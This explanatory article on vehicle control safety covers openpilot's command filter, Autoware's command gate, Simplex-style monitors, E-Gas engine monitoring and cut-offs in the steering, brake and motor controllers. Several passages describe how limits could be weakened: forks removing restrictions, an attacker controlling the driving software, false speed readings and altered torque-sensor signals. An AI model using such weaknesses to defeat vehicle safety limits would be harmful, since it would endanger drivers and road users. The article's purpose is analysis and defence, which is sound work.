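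Suppliers and carmakers rarely publish their specifications for control commands, and the response to a missing or excessive request can differ between models. A steering controller might trim an excessive request, ignore it, or report a fault and end the assistance. If requests stop, the controller is usually designed to end automatic steering but keep ordinary power assistance. Software that works with many models has to allow for these differences.

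Many cars permit much higher steering torque for automatic parking, which would be dangerous at motorway speed. The steering controller must therefore reliably confirm that the car is moving slowly, preferably from more than one source, and withdraw the higher limit as soon as the car speeds up.

The cap on assistance messages also doesn't limit requests that reach the steering controller by another route. Power steering measures the driver's effort with a torque sensor and adds to it. If a device changed the sensor's signal, the steering controller would treat the change as the driver's effort and apply power assistance without the limits on assistance messages. Such a device could overpower the driver if it failed, so it needs to be developed with the same rigour as the steering controller, typically ASIL D. It is better for the steering controller to check that the sensor's signals are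 consistent and to limit the motor's output whatever the source of the request.

Carmakers can also design an interface specifically for outside driving software. *Vehicle platform, autonomous driving system, and vehicle control interface box*, a patent document based on a 2021 Japanese application, describes a separate unit between the automated driving system and the base vehicle. The driving system has to send that unit a request even to change the vehicle's power mode, for example from sleep to drive.

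### What an owner's app can control

Many carmakers let apps control a car over the internet or from its built-in screen. These interfaces are much easier to reach than a steering controller, but they offer far less control over driving.

Tesla's *Vehicle Commands* lists the commands that outside developers can send to a customer's car. Most concern charging, heating, locks, windows and music. None steers, brakes or accelerates, and none switches on the driver-assistance system. The commands closest to driving send a destination to the navigation system or start the car remotely. Remote start works only if the owner has enabled keyless driving. An app can also schedule a software update.

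Two functions set a maximum speed for the car. Speed Limit Mode also forces gentler acceleration, while the newer parental controls can cap speed without limiting acceleration. Both use a four-digit PIN, which an owner or fleet manager can clear without entering it. Apps can therefore set or remove limits on how someone drives, but they cannot drive the car.

According to Tesla's instructions, developers must register a public key, a code that lets a car verify their commands, and get the customer's authorisation before sending commands. The car must also hold a virtual key for the app. A Tesla program signs each command with that key, and the car rejects unsigned commands. Most business vehicles, and Model S and Model X cars from before 2021, do not need the signing program.

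A signature proves who sent a command but not that the command is safe. Tesla addresses this by omitting driving commands from its list and attaching conditions to some others. The horn and headlight commands, for example, work only when the car is in park.

*VehiclePropertyIds* lists the values that software can read or change in a car running Android Automotive, Google's operating system for built-in car screens. Apps with permission can read how far the driver has pressed the accelerator or brake pedal, but no app can use these values to set either pedal's position. The target speed for cruise control is also read-only.

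Suitable software can change the cruise-control speed in Android through separate commands, although it cannot write the target speed directly. A copy of Android's source code hosted by OmniROM includes commands to raise or lower the target speed and to activate or suspend cruise control. The lane-centering command only activates or deactivates the feature, as Android's *ADAS vehicle properties* explains. Android distinguishes between a request for activation and successful activation, so the car can reject a request. For both features, the car's own assistance system still calculates the acceleration or steering.

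Both kinds of command require a permission that Android reserves for software signed with the system's key or pre-installed with special privileges, so an ordinary downloaded app cannot obtain it. The same restriction covers the settings that turn automatic emergency braking and driver-distraction monitoring on or off, and carmakers may make these settings read-only. If a carmaker leaves them writable, a fault in a privileged app could turn off one of these protections without sending a driving command.

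A 2025 update made the names of these values part of Android's public programming interface, but the existing permissions still apply, according to Android's release notes. The update also opened eight existing values to outside developers for uses such as navigation and weather. Carmakers can add their own values and block Android apps from using them, according to Android's *Vendor properties*, so the public list does not show everything the software in a particular car can control. Google extended Android Automotive beyond the screen in March 2026, but only to "the non-safety parts of vehicles", according to its *Connecting your car beyond the dashboard*.

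## Command filters between the driving computer and the car

A command filter blocks or trims requests outside set limits, which restricts what a fault in the driving software can make the car do. How much protection this gives depends mostly on where the filter runs and what it can check.

### A complex function and a simple checker

Engineers call this pattern doer and checker. The doer is the complex part, such as a neural network that turns camera images into steering commands. The checker is a much smaller program that blocks any command that breaks a fixed set of rules. If the checker works, the doer can fail without causing the harm the rules are meant to prevent, so a manufacturer can reserve its strictest development work for the checker.

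The checker is easier to verify than a neural network because it has far fewer possible inputs. Suppose it compares each torque request with the previous one, each request can take 601 whole-number values, and control is either permitted or not. A computer can test all of the roughly 720,000 combinations in seconds. A greyscale image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has about 10^24,082 possible versions. Nobody can test a network on more than a tiny fraction of those, or write down the correct steering for each. Engineers can also read a checker's rules line by line, whereas a network's behaviour depends on a vast set of learned numbers.

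In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) saw significant challenges in certifying the algorithms behind high-level autonomy, but thought existing software safety methods could work if designers separated the complex functions from simpler safety functions.

The Simplex architecture adds a second controller to the pattern. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a high-performance controller that nobody has shown to be safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers first used the architecture to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software on running systems. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the reasoning in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis that Sha supervised, writes that the combined system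 keeps the safety of the simple controller while gaining the features of the high-performance one.

Sha argues that two different versions of a program are not necessarily safer than one, contrary to a common intuition. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of university slides on Sha's paper, Foo explains that dividing development effort between versions can make a system more or less reliable, depending on the design. A simple, reliable core that keeps the critical functions going matters more.

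The safe controller only has to keep the system safe or bring it back to safety, so it doesn't have to drive as well as the controller it replaces. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority, meaning that the learned controller proposes actions but its power to act depends on the monitor.

The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while it can still recover. For a car heading towards a wall, that means before the remaining distance is shorter than the braking distance. Engineers calculate the set of conditions from which recovery is certain, and if they calculate it too cautiously, the monitor takes over too often. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for mobile robots by calculating the set during operation,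 according to the circumstances. The system stayed safe under deliberately introduced faults, and it protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitation. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the time available in each control cycle.

Most level 2 filters have no safe controller to switch to. They can block a command, and then the driver has to steer and brake.

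### How openpilot's filter works

comma.ai sells a windscreen-mounted device for about 999 dollars that runs openpilot on more than 350 car models. A wiring harness connects it to two of the car's CAN buses and splits one of them, so that the device can insert its own messages. Inside the device, the main computer runs the neural networks and calculates the commands. A separate microcontroller, which comma.ai calls a panda, stands between that computer and the car and runs the filter, a program written in C.

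The filter's microcontroller powers up in a silent mode, in which it sends nothing on the car's networks, according to a copy of the documentation for *opendbc*, comma.ai's software library for controlling cars. Before it can send anything, software has to select a safety mode, which contains the rules for a particular make of car. Release versions of the filter disable some of the more permissive modes, so using those requires different firmware. The choice of mode is a weak point in the separation because it comes from outside the filter. If the software identified the car wrongly, the filter could apply the wrong rules.

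Even after a mode is selected, the device can steer only while the filter's permission setting, which comma.ai describes in *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, is on. Permission begins when the driver turns on cruise control and ends when the driver cancels it. Pressing the brake must always end it immediately. While permission is off, the filter blocks the main computer's control messages. A fault in the neural network therefore cannot start steering the car before the driver engages the system, or keep steering it after the driver brakes.

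Once permission is on, the filter checks the size of each command and how far it differs from the last one. Suppose the limits are 3 newton-metres of torque and a change of 0.1 newton-metres per message, with 100 messages a second. The filter blocks a jump from zero to 3 newton-metres because it exceeds the second limit. A request that climbs by 0.1 per message passes and reaches 3 newton-metres after 0.3 seconds. The filter therefore prevents a sudden jolt, but it cannot detect whether a gradual climb is a mistake.

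In 2018 comma.ai's requirements limited acceleration to 2 m/s² and braking to 3.5 m/s². A driver also had to be able to correct the steering with less than 3 newton-metres of extra torque at the wheel. For cars controlled by steering torque, the company suggested that the filter allow less torque when it opposed the driver's.

After deliberately sending faulty commands to see how cars responded, comma.ai added these limits to the ones already in the car. It also tells developers to use only the messages that the carmaker designed for driver assistance, and to stay within the original specification, because the car's own controllers restrict what those messages can do.

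### What 0.9 seconds means

comma.ai bases its limits on two international standards, ISO 11270 for lane keeping and ISO 15622 for adaptive cruise control. According to *Safety*, the sideways limits in those standards mean that 0.9 seconds of maximum actuation moves the car one metre. That is at the short end of the 0.9 to 1.1 seconds calculated earlier from Regulation 171.

The standards limit how the car moves, but on many cars the filter limits torque, whose effect varies with the car and its speed. The 0.9 seconds therefore holds for a model only if someone has measured how that model responds and set its torque limit from that measurement. A limit that suits a new car may also be slightly wrong after its owner fits different tyres.

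A limit that blocks faulty commands also restricts correct ones. From 100 km/h, a car braking at 3.5 m/s² needs about 110 metres to stop. At 8 m/s², which is close to full braking on a dry road, it needs about 48 metres. But a filter that allowed full braking would protect the driver less against a false alarm on a clear motorway, so designers usually cap the assistance system's braking and leave hard braking to the driver or a separate emergency braking system.

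### Does safety depend on the neural network?

comma.ai makes a strong claim for this design: "none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network". Nor, it adds, does functional safety depend on anything else that runs on the main computer. Developers may therefore change the driving model, the display or the tuning as long as they leave the filter and driver monitoring alone.

The claim is convincing for the two dangers the filter addresses, commands that continue after the driver brakes and commands that move the car too abruptly, because even a much worse neural network would be held to the same limits. But functional safety, in the ISO 26262 sense, concerns hazards from malfunctions, and a network that works as designed but fails to recognise a lorry falls largely outside it. "Functionally safe" is therefore much narrower than "safe", as comma.ai partly acknowledges when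 it calls safety overall "a holistic thing".

The company's first principle, that the driver must always pay attention, is harder to reconcile with the claim. A camera watches the driver, and a neural network on the main computer judges whether the driver is distracted. comma.ai once found a 60% discrepancy between the rates of distraction alerts in real cars and in its offline tests. The network ran less accurately on the device's chip than on the desktop computers used for testing. comma.ai corrected a training error and adjusted the network, but a simple filter cannot check this kind of component. A driver who is looking at a phone also gets little benefit from the 0.9 seconds.

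comma.ai argues further that in a level 2 system "doing nothing is always a safe option". This makes the filter simple, because its response to any problem is to block the command. But a car that suddenly loses steering torque halfway round a bend starts to run wide. The NHTSA study of lane centering rated such a loss at ASIL B even with an engaged driver. comma.ai's 2018 requirements recognised the problem by requiring that a driver have at least one second to respond to such a loss. A filter cannot supply the missing torque. It can only limit how much the car relied on that torque beforehand.

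### Testing the filter's code

Because the filter is small, comma.ai can test it more strictly than the driving software. The company's programmers follow rules from MISRA C:2012, a set of guidelines that excludes error-prone uses of C. One tool searches the code for common mistakes and violations of those rules. Code that triggers a compiler warning does not build.

The safety logic for each supported car variant has unit tests, which run small pieces of code with known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. These tests must run every line of the code at least once. A mutation test deliberately breaks MISRA coding rules to confirm that the checking tool detects the violations. Before each release, comma.ai also tests openpilot in simulation, on real devices and in cars.

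Running every line of code in testing does not prove the rules correct, though it is a demanding target for most software. A line that compares torque with 30 instead of 3 runs without error, and only a test with a value between the two would reveal the mistake. If the same person wrote the code and the test and misunderstood the car, both could contain the same wrong limit.

comma.ai follows guidelines from ISO 26262, but its safety page assigns the filter no ASIL and gives no warranty that openpilot is fit for any purpose. Publishing the code partly makes up for this, since anyone can inspect the limits, which is rarely possible with a carmaker's system.

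### Autoware's command gate

Autoware puts its filter, the command gate, at the end of its own software. After the gate selects a source, it applies a "final guard" to that source's commands, according to the Autoware Foundation's *vehicle_cmd_gate*.

Autoware's command gate limits speed, acceleration, jerk, steering angle, steering rate and the difference between the requested and current steering angles. Most of these limits vary with speed. The team adapting Autoware sets values at several speeds, and the gate interpolates between them. If the team allows 30 degrees of steering at 5 metres per second and 10 degrees at 15, the gate allows 20 degrees at 10 metres per second. A second set of limits applies during the change to automated driving, when commands from the new source might differ greatly from what the vehicle is already doing.

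Autoware's gate reduces an excessive command to the limit and sends it on, whereas openpilot's filter blocks it. The vehicle therefore keeps receiving commands under Autoware, which matters when nobody may be ready to take the wheel. The gate also reports when it intervenes. Its developers intend it to remove abnormal values, not to smooth the ride, so frequent interventions suggest that the control software needs tuning.

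On a vehicle controlled through pedal positions, a tight jerk limit at low speed prevents a quick switch from brake to accelerator, so the vehicle may start slowly or roll backwards on a hill. Autoware's developers once included special code for starting and stopping, but removed it because it was complex and carefully chosen settings could do the same job.

For emergencies, the gate accepts a separate set of commands and monitors heartbeats, regular signals that show a connected program is still running. By default, it will not start without the heartbeat of the external emergency-stop function, so a team that does not use that function has to turn the check off. However, a program can keep sending heartbeats while its calculations are wrong.

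A second package, Autoware Foundation's *autoware_control_command_gate*, can generate its own stop command, and switches to it when commands from the selected source time out. This is closer to Simplex than openpilot's filter is, because a simple action replaces the complex controller. It is still a very basic fallback, since stopping in a motorway lane can also be dangerous.

Both gates are Autoware packages, and neither is described as needing a separate computer. They therefore normally run on the same computer as the driving software, which makes them grade 2 limits. If the operating system freezes, the controller, the gate and the built-in stop can all fail together, leaving only the emergency stop that the vehicle itself must make when it stops receiving commands. Because Autoware's programs communicate by messages, a team could move the gate to a second computer and raise it to grade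 3.

| | openpilot's filter | Autoware's command gate |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Separate microcontroller | Normally the same computer as the driving software |
| Grade of enforcement | 3 | 2 |
| Response to an excessive command | Blocks it | Trims it to the limit |
| Fallback | The driver | An emergency command or built-in stop |

These filters differ in how much they would restrict an attacker who knew the whole design and had taken control of the driving software. On openpilot, the attacker could steer towards the next lane at the maximum permitted rate, but could not exceed the limits or continue after the driver braked without also replacing the filter. On a typical Autoware computer, the attacker might be able to stop the gate or bypass it. With Dataspeed's controller, the attacker could raise the limits to the ends of their ranges. An ordinary fault is much less likely to cause the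 worst case, but considering an attacker shows which parts of the driving software still matter for safety.

### Permitted commands that are wrong for the road

A filter that checks size and rate has no information about the road. It would pass a gentle turn into oncoming traffic, and it cannot react when the driving software fails to send a needed command.

In September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into openpilot. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the five crashes involved stopped vehicles, killed three people and injured 11. In one crash, in Louisiana in February 2026, a Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car stopped in a motorway lane with its warning lights on, killing two passengers in the Toyota's back seat. The Toyota was running FrogPilot, a modified version of openpilot, according to the Chinese technology report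 *999美元自己装一套智驾出事了！Openpilot涉5起事故致3死 NHTSA立案调查* (快科技, 2026). NHTSA's initial review suggested that openpilot may not adequately detect and respond to stopped or slow vehicles, a weakness that comma.ai acknowledges.

The investigation is at an early stage. A device that was switched on was not necessarily controlling the car's speed, since on some models openpilot only steers and the original cruise control manages speed. But if the initial review is right, even a perfect filter would not have helped, because the system failed to act, and holding a steady speed towards a stationary vehicle breaks no limit on acceleration or torque.

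A more advanced checker could compare the command with the car's surroundings. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) uses as an example a monitor that takes the car's speed, the distance to an object ahead and the closing speed, and either allows the planned movement or intervenes. At a distance of 40 metres and a closing speed of 25 metres per second, the car would hit the object in 1.6 seconds, so the monitor should intervene.

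The arithmetic is simple, but the monitor needs a measurement of the 40 metres. If it takes the distance from the driving software, it will miss whatever that software missed. If it has its own camera and recognition program, it may need its own neural network, and engineers can then no longer verify the monitor exhaustively.

*Certified Control* (2021) argues that this is a general problem for conventional monitors in cars. A monitor should be verifiable (small enough for formal proof or exhaustive testing), sensitive (able to keep the car safe across a wide range of typical conditions), and tolerant (able to avoid interfering with acceptable driving). A monitor can be perfectly sensitive by never letting the car move, or perfectly tolerant by never intervening, but combining sensitivity and tolerance seems to require complex perception, which makes the monitor unverifiable.

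By this standard, openpilot's filter is verifiable and tolerant but hardly sensitive to anything outside the car. That is defensible for a level 2 system, provided the driver is watching the road. The filter then handles failures that happen too quickly for a person to correct, and the driver handles those that require an understanding of traffic.

### Signals from the car

The filter uses the car's own messages to detect whether the driver has engaged cruise control or pressed the brake. If a brake message is missing or misread, the filter can keep allowing the driving computer's commands after it should have blocked them. Detecting a brake press that didn't happen is less dangerous but still disruptive. comma.ai has had to fix a fault that caused this error in the filter or the driving software on some General Motors cars.

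The driving software and the filter read the same messages separately, and their results sometimes differ. If the driving software treats the system as engaged and the filter does not, the filter blocks the commands. If this continues long enough, the car's steering or brake controller may report a fault and end the assistance.

comma.ai counted these mismatches in two older versions of openpilot. In version 0.8.12, it recorded 152 in about 40,200 hours of engaged driving, or one every 264 hours. In version 0.8.13 there were again 152, but in only about 21,800 hours, or one every 144. Most of the increase came from a mistake in the filter's rules for Nissan cars. The mistake had been there from the start, and nobody noticed until the new version began to trigger it.

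Even small programs can contain errors that persist for a long time. This one made the filter withdraw permission when it should not have, which erred on the side of caution, although the driver still lost assistance without warning. An error that made the filter wrongly permit commands would be harder to find, because it causes no mismatch as long as the driving software works correctly.

A design can reduce its dependence on any one signal by withdrawing permission when expected messages stop arriving, or by comparing two sources for the same fact. However, each of these checks makes the filter larger and adds another condition that can interrupt the assistance.

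### Modified versions

Because openpilot is open source, anyone can publish a changed version, known as a fork. The filter is also software, so a fork can change its limits or replace it. 快科技 reports that some forks that may have been involved in the crashes bypass some of the official version's safety restrictions. It is unknown whether the fork in the Louisiana crash had changed anything relevant to it.

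Even a change that looks harmless can be hard to make safely. openpilot used to disengage whenever the driver pressed the accelerator, which many owners disliked. Forks added an option to keep it engaged, often by just removing the code that cancelled control. When comma.ai later added the option itself, it had to change much more. Its filter now blocks acceleration and braking commands while the driver is pressing the pedal, and the driving software plans a smooth return to automatic speed control afterwards.

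comma.ai's reply to the problem is a set of rules for forks. Developers must not disable or weaken driver monitoring or the checks for excessive actuation. A fork that changes the filter's code may not use the openpilot trademark, must keep the full set of safety tests and pass them all, and must add tests for whatever it changes. comma.ai bans forks that break the rules, and their users, from its servers.

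The requirement to keep the tests is the most useful of these because it lets a careful developer find out when a change has removed a protection. It is less effective against a careless developer, who could edit a test along with the limit it checks. The ban is imposed after a violation and affects online services. A car's steering controller will still accept correctly formed messages from a banned device, so the remaining limits are those that the steering supplier built into the controller.

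## Limits and cut-offs inside the steering, brake and drive controllers

The steering, brake and drive controllers are the last computers before the wheels, and they usually enforce the strongest limits in the car. Every electronic command passes through one of them, whether it comes from the carmaker's software or an add-on device, so their limits also apply to faulty commands caused by earlier mistakes. These controllers also measure directly what their actuators are doing, but they have almost no information about the road.

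### Why power steering needs a limit

In electric power steering, the driver's effort twists a thin bar in the steering column, a sensor measures the twist, and the controller calculates how much torque the motor should add. The motor produces around one horsepower, enough to overpower a driver steering the other way. The mechanical link between the steering wheel and the front wheels doesn't help then, because the motor pushes on the same link, so the driver regains control only when the motor stops pushing.

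The amount of steering torque that is dangerous depends on the car's speed. Turning the wheels of a stationary car takes a lot of force because the tyres scrub against the road, so the controller provides the most assistance during parking. At higher speeds, a small steering angle has a large effect. In a car with 2.8 metres between its axles, turning the front wheels by one degree produces a sideways acceleration of about 0.05 m/s² at 10 km/h and about 4.8 m/s² at 100 km/h. The controller therefore reduces its assistance as speed rises. It applies a separate, much lower cap to torque requested by a driver-assistance system, because the driver has not asked for that torque and may have to resist it.

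Safety analysts typically rate unrequested steering ASIL D. They usually rate too much or too little assistance in a turn the driver has started ASIL C, because the car still partly responds to the driver. They rate a sudden loss of assistance ASIL B, provided the driver can still steer by hand.

Infineon's *32-bit TriCore™ AURIX™ microcontroller*, a guide to the chips in a power steering controller, allows on the order of milliseconds to detect unwanted steering. A rough calculation shows why. If a faulty motor turns the steering wheel at 500 degrees per second, and the front wheels turn one degree for every 16 at the steering wheel, the front wheels turn 0.3 degrees in 10 milliseconds. At 100 km/h, that corresponds to 1.5 m/s² of sideways acceleration. In 100 milliseconds they turn 3 degrees, which corresponds to 15 m/s², well beyond the grip of ordinary tyres.

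The controller can react that quickly only if its sensor readings are reliable. In Infineon's example, the torque sensor has two sensing elements whose outputs move in opposite directions. As an illustration, both might read 2.5 volts when the driver applies no torque. A pull to the left raises one to 3.0 volts and lowers the other to 2.0, so the sum stays at 5. Electrical interference that adds half a volt to both changes the sum to 6, which reveals the fault.

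Cutting the current to the motor leaves the system in a safe state only if the motor can then turn freely. If a failed transistor connects two of the motor's windings, the motor resists turning, much as a generator does under load. Some controllers therefore have extra switches in the wires to the motor. Steer-by-wire cars, which normally have no mechanical link to fall back on, need redundant control paths and power supplies instead, according to iTeh Standards' *Road vehicles — Steer-by-wire systems — System safety guidelines*.

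Cutting all assistance is not always necessary. *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*, by Becker, Brewer and colleagues, lists a milder safe state that switches off assistance at high speed, when the motor's torque is most dangerous, but keeps it for parking, when the driver needs it most.

Losing steering assistance is also a hazard. Tesla recalled about 376,000 US cars in early 2025 because a defect could make the steering much heavier, especially at low speed. NHTSA closed its investigation after the recall (Quartz, 2026). Salih and Olawoyin (2020), in *Computation of Safety Architecture for Electric Power Steering System*, argue that a sudden loss of assistance now deserves a more severe rating, because forces at the steering rack have grown and more driver-assistance functions depend on the motor. They also propose linking torque ranges to the controllability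 classes in ISO 26262. The standard describes those classes in words, such as "difficult to control", so numbers would give suppliers a firmer basis for choosing a torque cap.

### The E-Gas concept for engines

Engine controllers are a well-documented example of limits on an actuator's own software. In a modern petrol or diesel car, no cable connects the accelerator pedal to the engine. A computer reads the pedal and sets the engine's torque, so a software error could in principle make the car accelerate by itself. Audi, BMW, Daimler, Porsche and Volkswagen compared their protections against this, found them almost identical, and agreed on a shared version called E-Gas, which other companies may also use. *E-gas Monitoring Concept* (2019), an engineer's commentary on the carmakers' document, lists the document's 17 principles.

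E-Gas has three levels. Level 1 is the software that turns the pedal position into a torque and operates the throttle, fuel and ignition. Level 2 is a separate, simpler program that usually runs on the same processor. It calculates the highest torque that the driver's request could justify, estimates the torque the engine is producing, and intervenes if the estimate is higher. Level 3 checks the processor with the help of a separate monitoring circuit.

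Suppose the driver presses the pedal a fifth of the way down. (All values here are illustrative.) The pedal has two sensors, one designed to give half the voltage of the other. They read 1.0 and 0.5 volts, which is the correct ratio, so the controller accepts the reading. Level 1 looks up 60 newton-metres for that pedal position and engine speed, adds 10 to drive the air conditioning, and sets the throttle to produce 70. Level 2 makes its own calculation, also gets 70, and adds a tolerance of 20 to set a limit of 90. It estimates from the airflow and engine speed that the engine is producing 72 newton-metres, so it does not intervene.

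Now suppose an error in level 1 raises the request to 200 newton-metres. As the engine responds, the level 2 estimate rises above 90. A single bad reading should not cut the engine's power, so level 2 acts only if the excess persists for 200 milliseconds. E-Gas distinguishes between an assumed defect and a confirmed one for this purpose. Level 2 then limits the throttle or cuts the fuel. In a 1,500-kilogram car in a middle gear, the extra 130 newton-metres adds roughly 1.7 m/s² of acceleration, so the error adds little more than 1 km/h before the power drops.

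The tolerance lets smaller errors through. If level 1 produced 85 newton-metres instead of 70, level 2 would do nothing, and the car would accelerate about 0.2 m/s² harder than the driver intended. Most drivers would correct that by easing off the pedal, perhaps without noticing. A tighter tolerance would catch the error, but it would interrupt the engine more often when nothing was wrong, for example when the torque estimate was slightly off in cold weather.

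### Questioning the processor

A damaged processor could get the level 1 and level 2 calculations wrong at the same time. To detect such damage, the monitoring circuit regularly tests the processor, for example by sending it a number to put through test calculations within a set time. After too many wrong or late results, the circuit disables the power stages, which operate parts such as the throttle motor, and the processor can no longer make the engine accelerate the car. The test would not detect a wrong tolerance in level 2, because the tolerance does not affect the results.

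dSPACE, a maker of development tools, has built a version of E-Gas into a computer for test cars. Its monitoring chip has its own power supply and clock, so it can still act if the main processor's supply fails. The chip can run up to 15 question-and-answer monitors at once, each with up to 16 questions and answers. Unlike an ordinary watchdog, a timer that the processor has to reset regularly, the questions reveal whether the processor still calculates correctly. After a fault, the unit can open a relay, which a test team could use to activate a back-up controller.

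A cut-off that a car almost never needs can fail without anyone noticing. E-Gas therefore requires a test of the redundant shut-off paths in every driving cycle. It permits stopping the engine only when no other response would keep the car controllable, because suddenly losing power can be dangerous, for example while overtaking.

### Requests from outside the engine controller

E-Gas is much weaker against a wrong request from another computer. While adaptive cruise control is controlling the speed, the driver's foot is off the accelerator, so level 2 has to count the cruise control's request as well as the pedal, or it would block all acceleration. If a fault makes the driving computer request 150 newton-metres when 70 would be right, level 2 permits 170, estimates that the engine is producing about 150, and detects no fault.

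The E-Gas principles make the sender of a request responsible for its content. The engine controller only has to check that the request is current and arrived intact. It can also cap the torque that cruise control requests, but below the cap it relies on the sender to get the request right.

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), which applies a similar design to an AI estimate of battery charge, explains that the complex function has to meet some safety requirements itself unless the monitor can intervene in every type of failure. So even with E-Gas in the engine controller, the developers of the driving software still have to prevent it from requesting acceleration towards a stationary car.

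### Shutting off an electric motor

Texas Instruments (2023) considers E-Gas suitable for systems other than engines, as long as it fits their timing, environment and fault-detection methods. Electric cars have a similar chain from pedal to torque, described in *A Cause of Sudden Acceleration in Battery Powered Electric Vehicles Rev 3* (2023). Two or more sensors read the accelerator pedal, and a pedal map converts the reading into a torque request. A second map converts the request into motor currents, and a control loop keeps the actual currents close to those values. The paper also proposes its own theory of what goes wrong in the chain. In March 2026, NHTSA closed a petition about unintended acceleration in Teslas, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Closes Defect Petition Covering 2 Million Tesla Vehicles* (2026).

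An electric motor can change its torque faster than an engine can, and it can also brake the car or push it backwards. Nasir and Vanzieleghem (2025), in *Silicon Carbide Inverter Solutions Enable Functionally Safe Drivetrain Design*, give the safety targets for an inverter module made by their company, CISSOID:

| Fault | Time before it becomes dangerous | Target rating | Rating achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
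| Accelerating torque without a command | 50 ms | ASIL D | ASIL D |
| Braking torque without a command | 50 ms | ASIL D | ASIL C |
| Torque in the wrong direction | 50 ms | ASIL D | ASIL D |
| Fire or overheating | 100 ms | ASIL C | ASIL C |
| Loss of torque | 2,000 ms | Ordinary quality management | ASIL C |

The car has to detect the fault and reach a safe state within the time shown. If the unwanted torque accelerated the car at 5 m/s², it would gain about 0.9 km/h in 50 milliseconds. The time allowed for a loss of torque is much longer, which gives designers a good reason to shut the motor off when in doubt. The module missed its target for unwanted braking, so a carmaker that needed ASIL D for that fault would have to add protection elsewhere.

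CISSOID's module uses comparators, circuits that compare a current or voltage with a threshold, to detect abnormal values in about 50 nanoseconds. Its software takes a few milliseconds to detect problems such as excessive motor speed or a faulty rotor-position sensor. That still leaves most of the 50 milliseconds available.

The controller estimates torque from the motor's currents and the position of its rotor, so the torque can be wrong even when current and voltage are normal. If the position reading is off by half of the motor's magnetic cycle, a simple magnet motor pushes backwards at full strength, while an estimate based on the same reading still shows the requested forward torque. A useful torque monitor therefore needs a second position signal or other independent evidence, such as whether the car is speeding up or slowing down.

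After a monitor detects a fault, the inverter can stop the motor from driving the car in two ways. The gate drivers can turn off all six power switches, which is usually better at low speed. But a spinning motor with magnets in its rotor also generates electricity. If it generates 600 volts and the battery is at 400, current flows back through the inverter even with every switch off, which brakes the car unexpectedly and can damage the electronics. At high speed, the inverter can instead create an active short circuit by turning on the three switches on one side and keeping the other three off. The current then circulates inside the motor and does not reach the battery. This also causes some braking, which can be strong at low speed.

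Infineon makes gate drivers that support both methods. CISSOID's module has a separate input through which another computer in the car can request a safe state, and the module detects the request in about 50 nanoseconds. If software in that computer controls the signal, the input is not a hardware interlock. Shutting off the motor does not stop the car, so the driver or another system still has to brake.

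### Limits in the brake controller

A brake controller has to keep false requests from causing hard braking without ever preventing the driver from braking. Adaptive cruise control typically requests a deceleration, which the brake controller converts into hydraulic pressure. The controller first checks that the request is valid and recent, then caps the deceleration and limits how quickly the pressure builds.

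Suppose the cap is 3.5 m/s² and a faulty driving computer requests 9 m/s². The car brakes at 3.5 m/s², so in one second it loses about 13 km/h instead of 32. The braking is still unwanted, but a driver behind has a much better chance of avoiding a collision.

Automatic emergency braking needs most of the tyres' grip, so the brake controller has to give it a higher limit. The controller can restrict how long the braking lasts or how much speed it removes, but it relies more heavily on the emergency braking system to request braking only when necessary.

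The brake controller adjusts the pressure at each wheel. If a wheel is about to lock, anti-lock braking reduces its pressure, whether the driver or a computer requested the braking. This limit varies with the road surface, since a wheel locks at a much lower brake pressure on ice than on dry asphalt.

Braking only the left wheels pulls a car to the left, and stability control uses this effect to correct a skid. Becker and colleagues suggest that the brakes could carry out steering commands if a fault shuts down the electronic part of the steering. This would help a driver who is slow to take over, because the usual safe state for power steering depends on somebody being able to steer immediately. It would also give the driving computer a second way to turn the car, one that the steering controller's torque cap does not cover, so the brake controller would need its own limit on the difference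 in braking between the two sides.

Conventional hydraulic brakes have a physical protection against electrical failure. When the anti-lock unit loses power, springs return its valves to positions that connect the pedal to the wheel brakes. The driver can still brake, but without anti-lock control and possibly with a heavier pedal. This protection does not limit what the brake controller can do while it is working.

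### Which protections are software

A cut-off can be a line of code, a separate chip or a switch. The table sorts the main protections by what enforces them.

| Protection | What enforces it | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on requested steering torque | Software in the steering controller | Excessive requests from the driving computer |
| Cap on requested braking | Software in the brake controller | Excessive requests from the driving computer |
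| Level 2 torque check | Software, usually on the same processor as the function | Errors in the level 1 software |
| Question-and-answer check | Independent monitor | A processor that has stopped or miscalculates |
| Line that disables the power stages | Hardware cut-off, operated by the monitor | Further actuation after the monitor finds a fault |
| Overcurrent protection in a gate driver | Hardware interlock | Short circuits and damage to the electronics |
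| Spring-returned brake valves | Hardware | Loss of the driver's braking in a power failure |

The cap on requested steering torque is a grade 3 limit on the driving computer. If the cap is part of the steering controller's own software, it is only a grade 1 limit on that software, so a supplier still needs a second check inside the steering controller.

None of the protections in the table uses the road's speed limit. A family car needs roughly 25 kilowatts to hold 130 km/h on a level road and can use several times as much for a few seconds when joining a motorway. A power limit low enough to prevent speeding in a town would prevent the car from accelerating safely elsewhere. Some drive controllers also enforce a top speed, but carmakers choose it to suit the car, and it is usually far above the road's speed limit.

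### When a limit receives the wrong speed

A steering limit that varies with speed works only if the controller receives the correct speed. Suppose the limit on requested torque is 8 newton-metres below 10 km/h and 2 newton-metres above 80 km/h. If the controller receives a reading of 8 km/h while the car is travelling at 100 km/h, it will permit four times as much torque as it should. The checks on the processor will not detect the error, because neither the software nor the hardware is faulty.

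comma.ai has warned about this weakness. With a false speed, the steering limit loses its protection, and the motor can turn the wheels so fast that the car leaves the road or rolls over before even an attentive driver reacts. The company reached this conclusion partly from its own trial on a closed airstrip.

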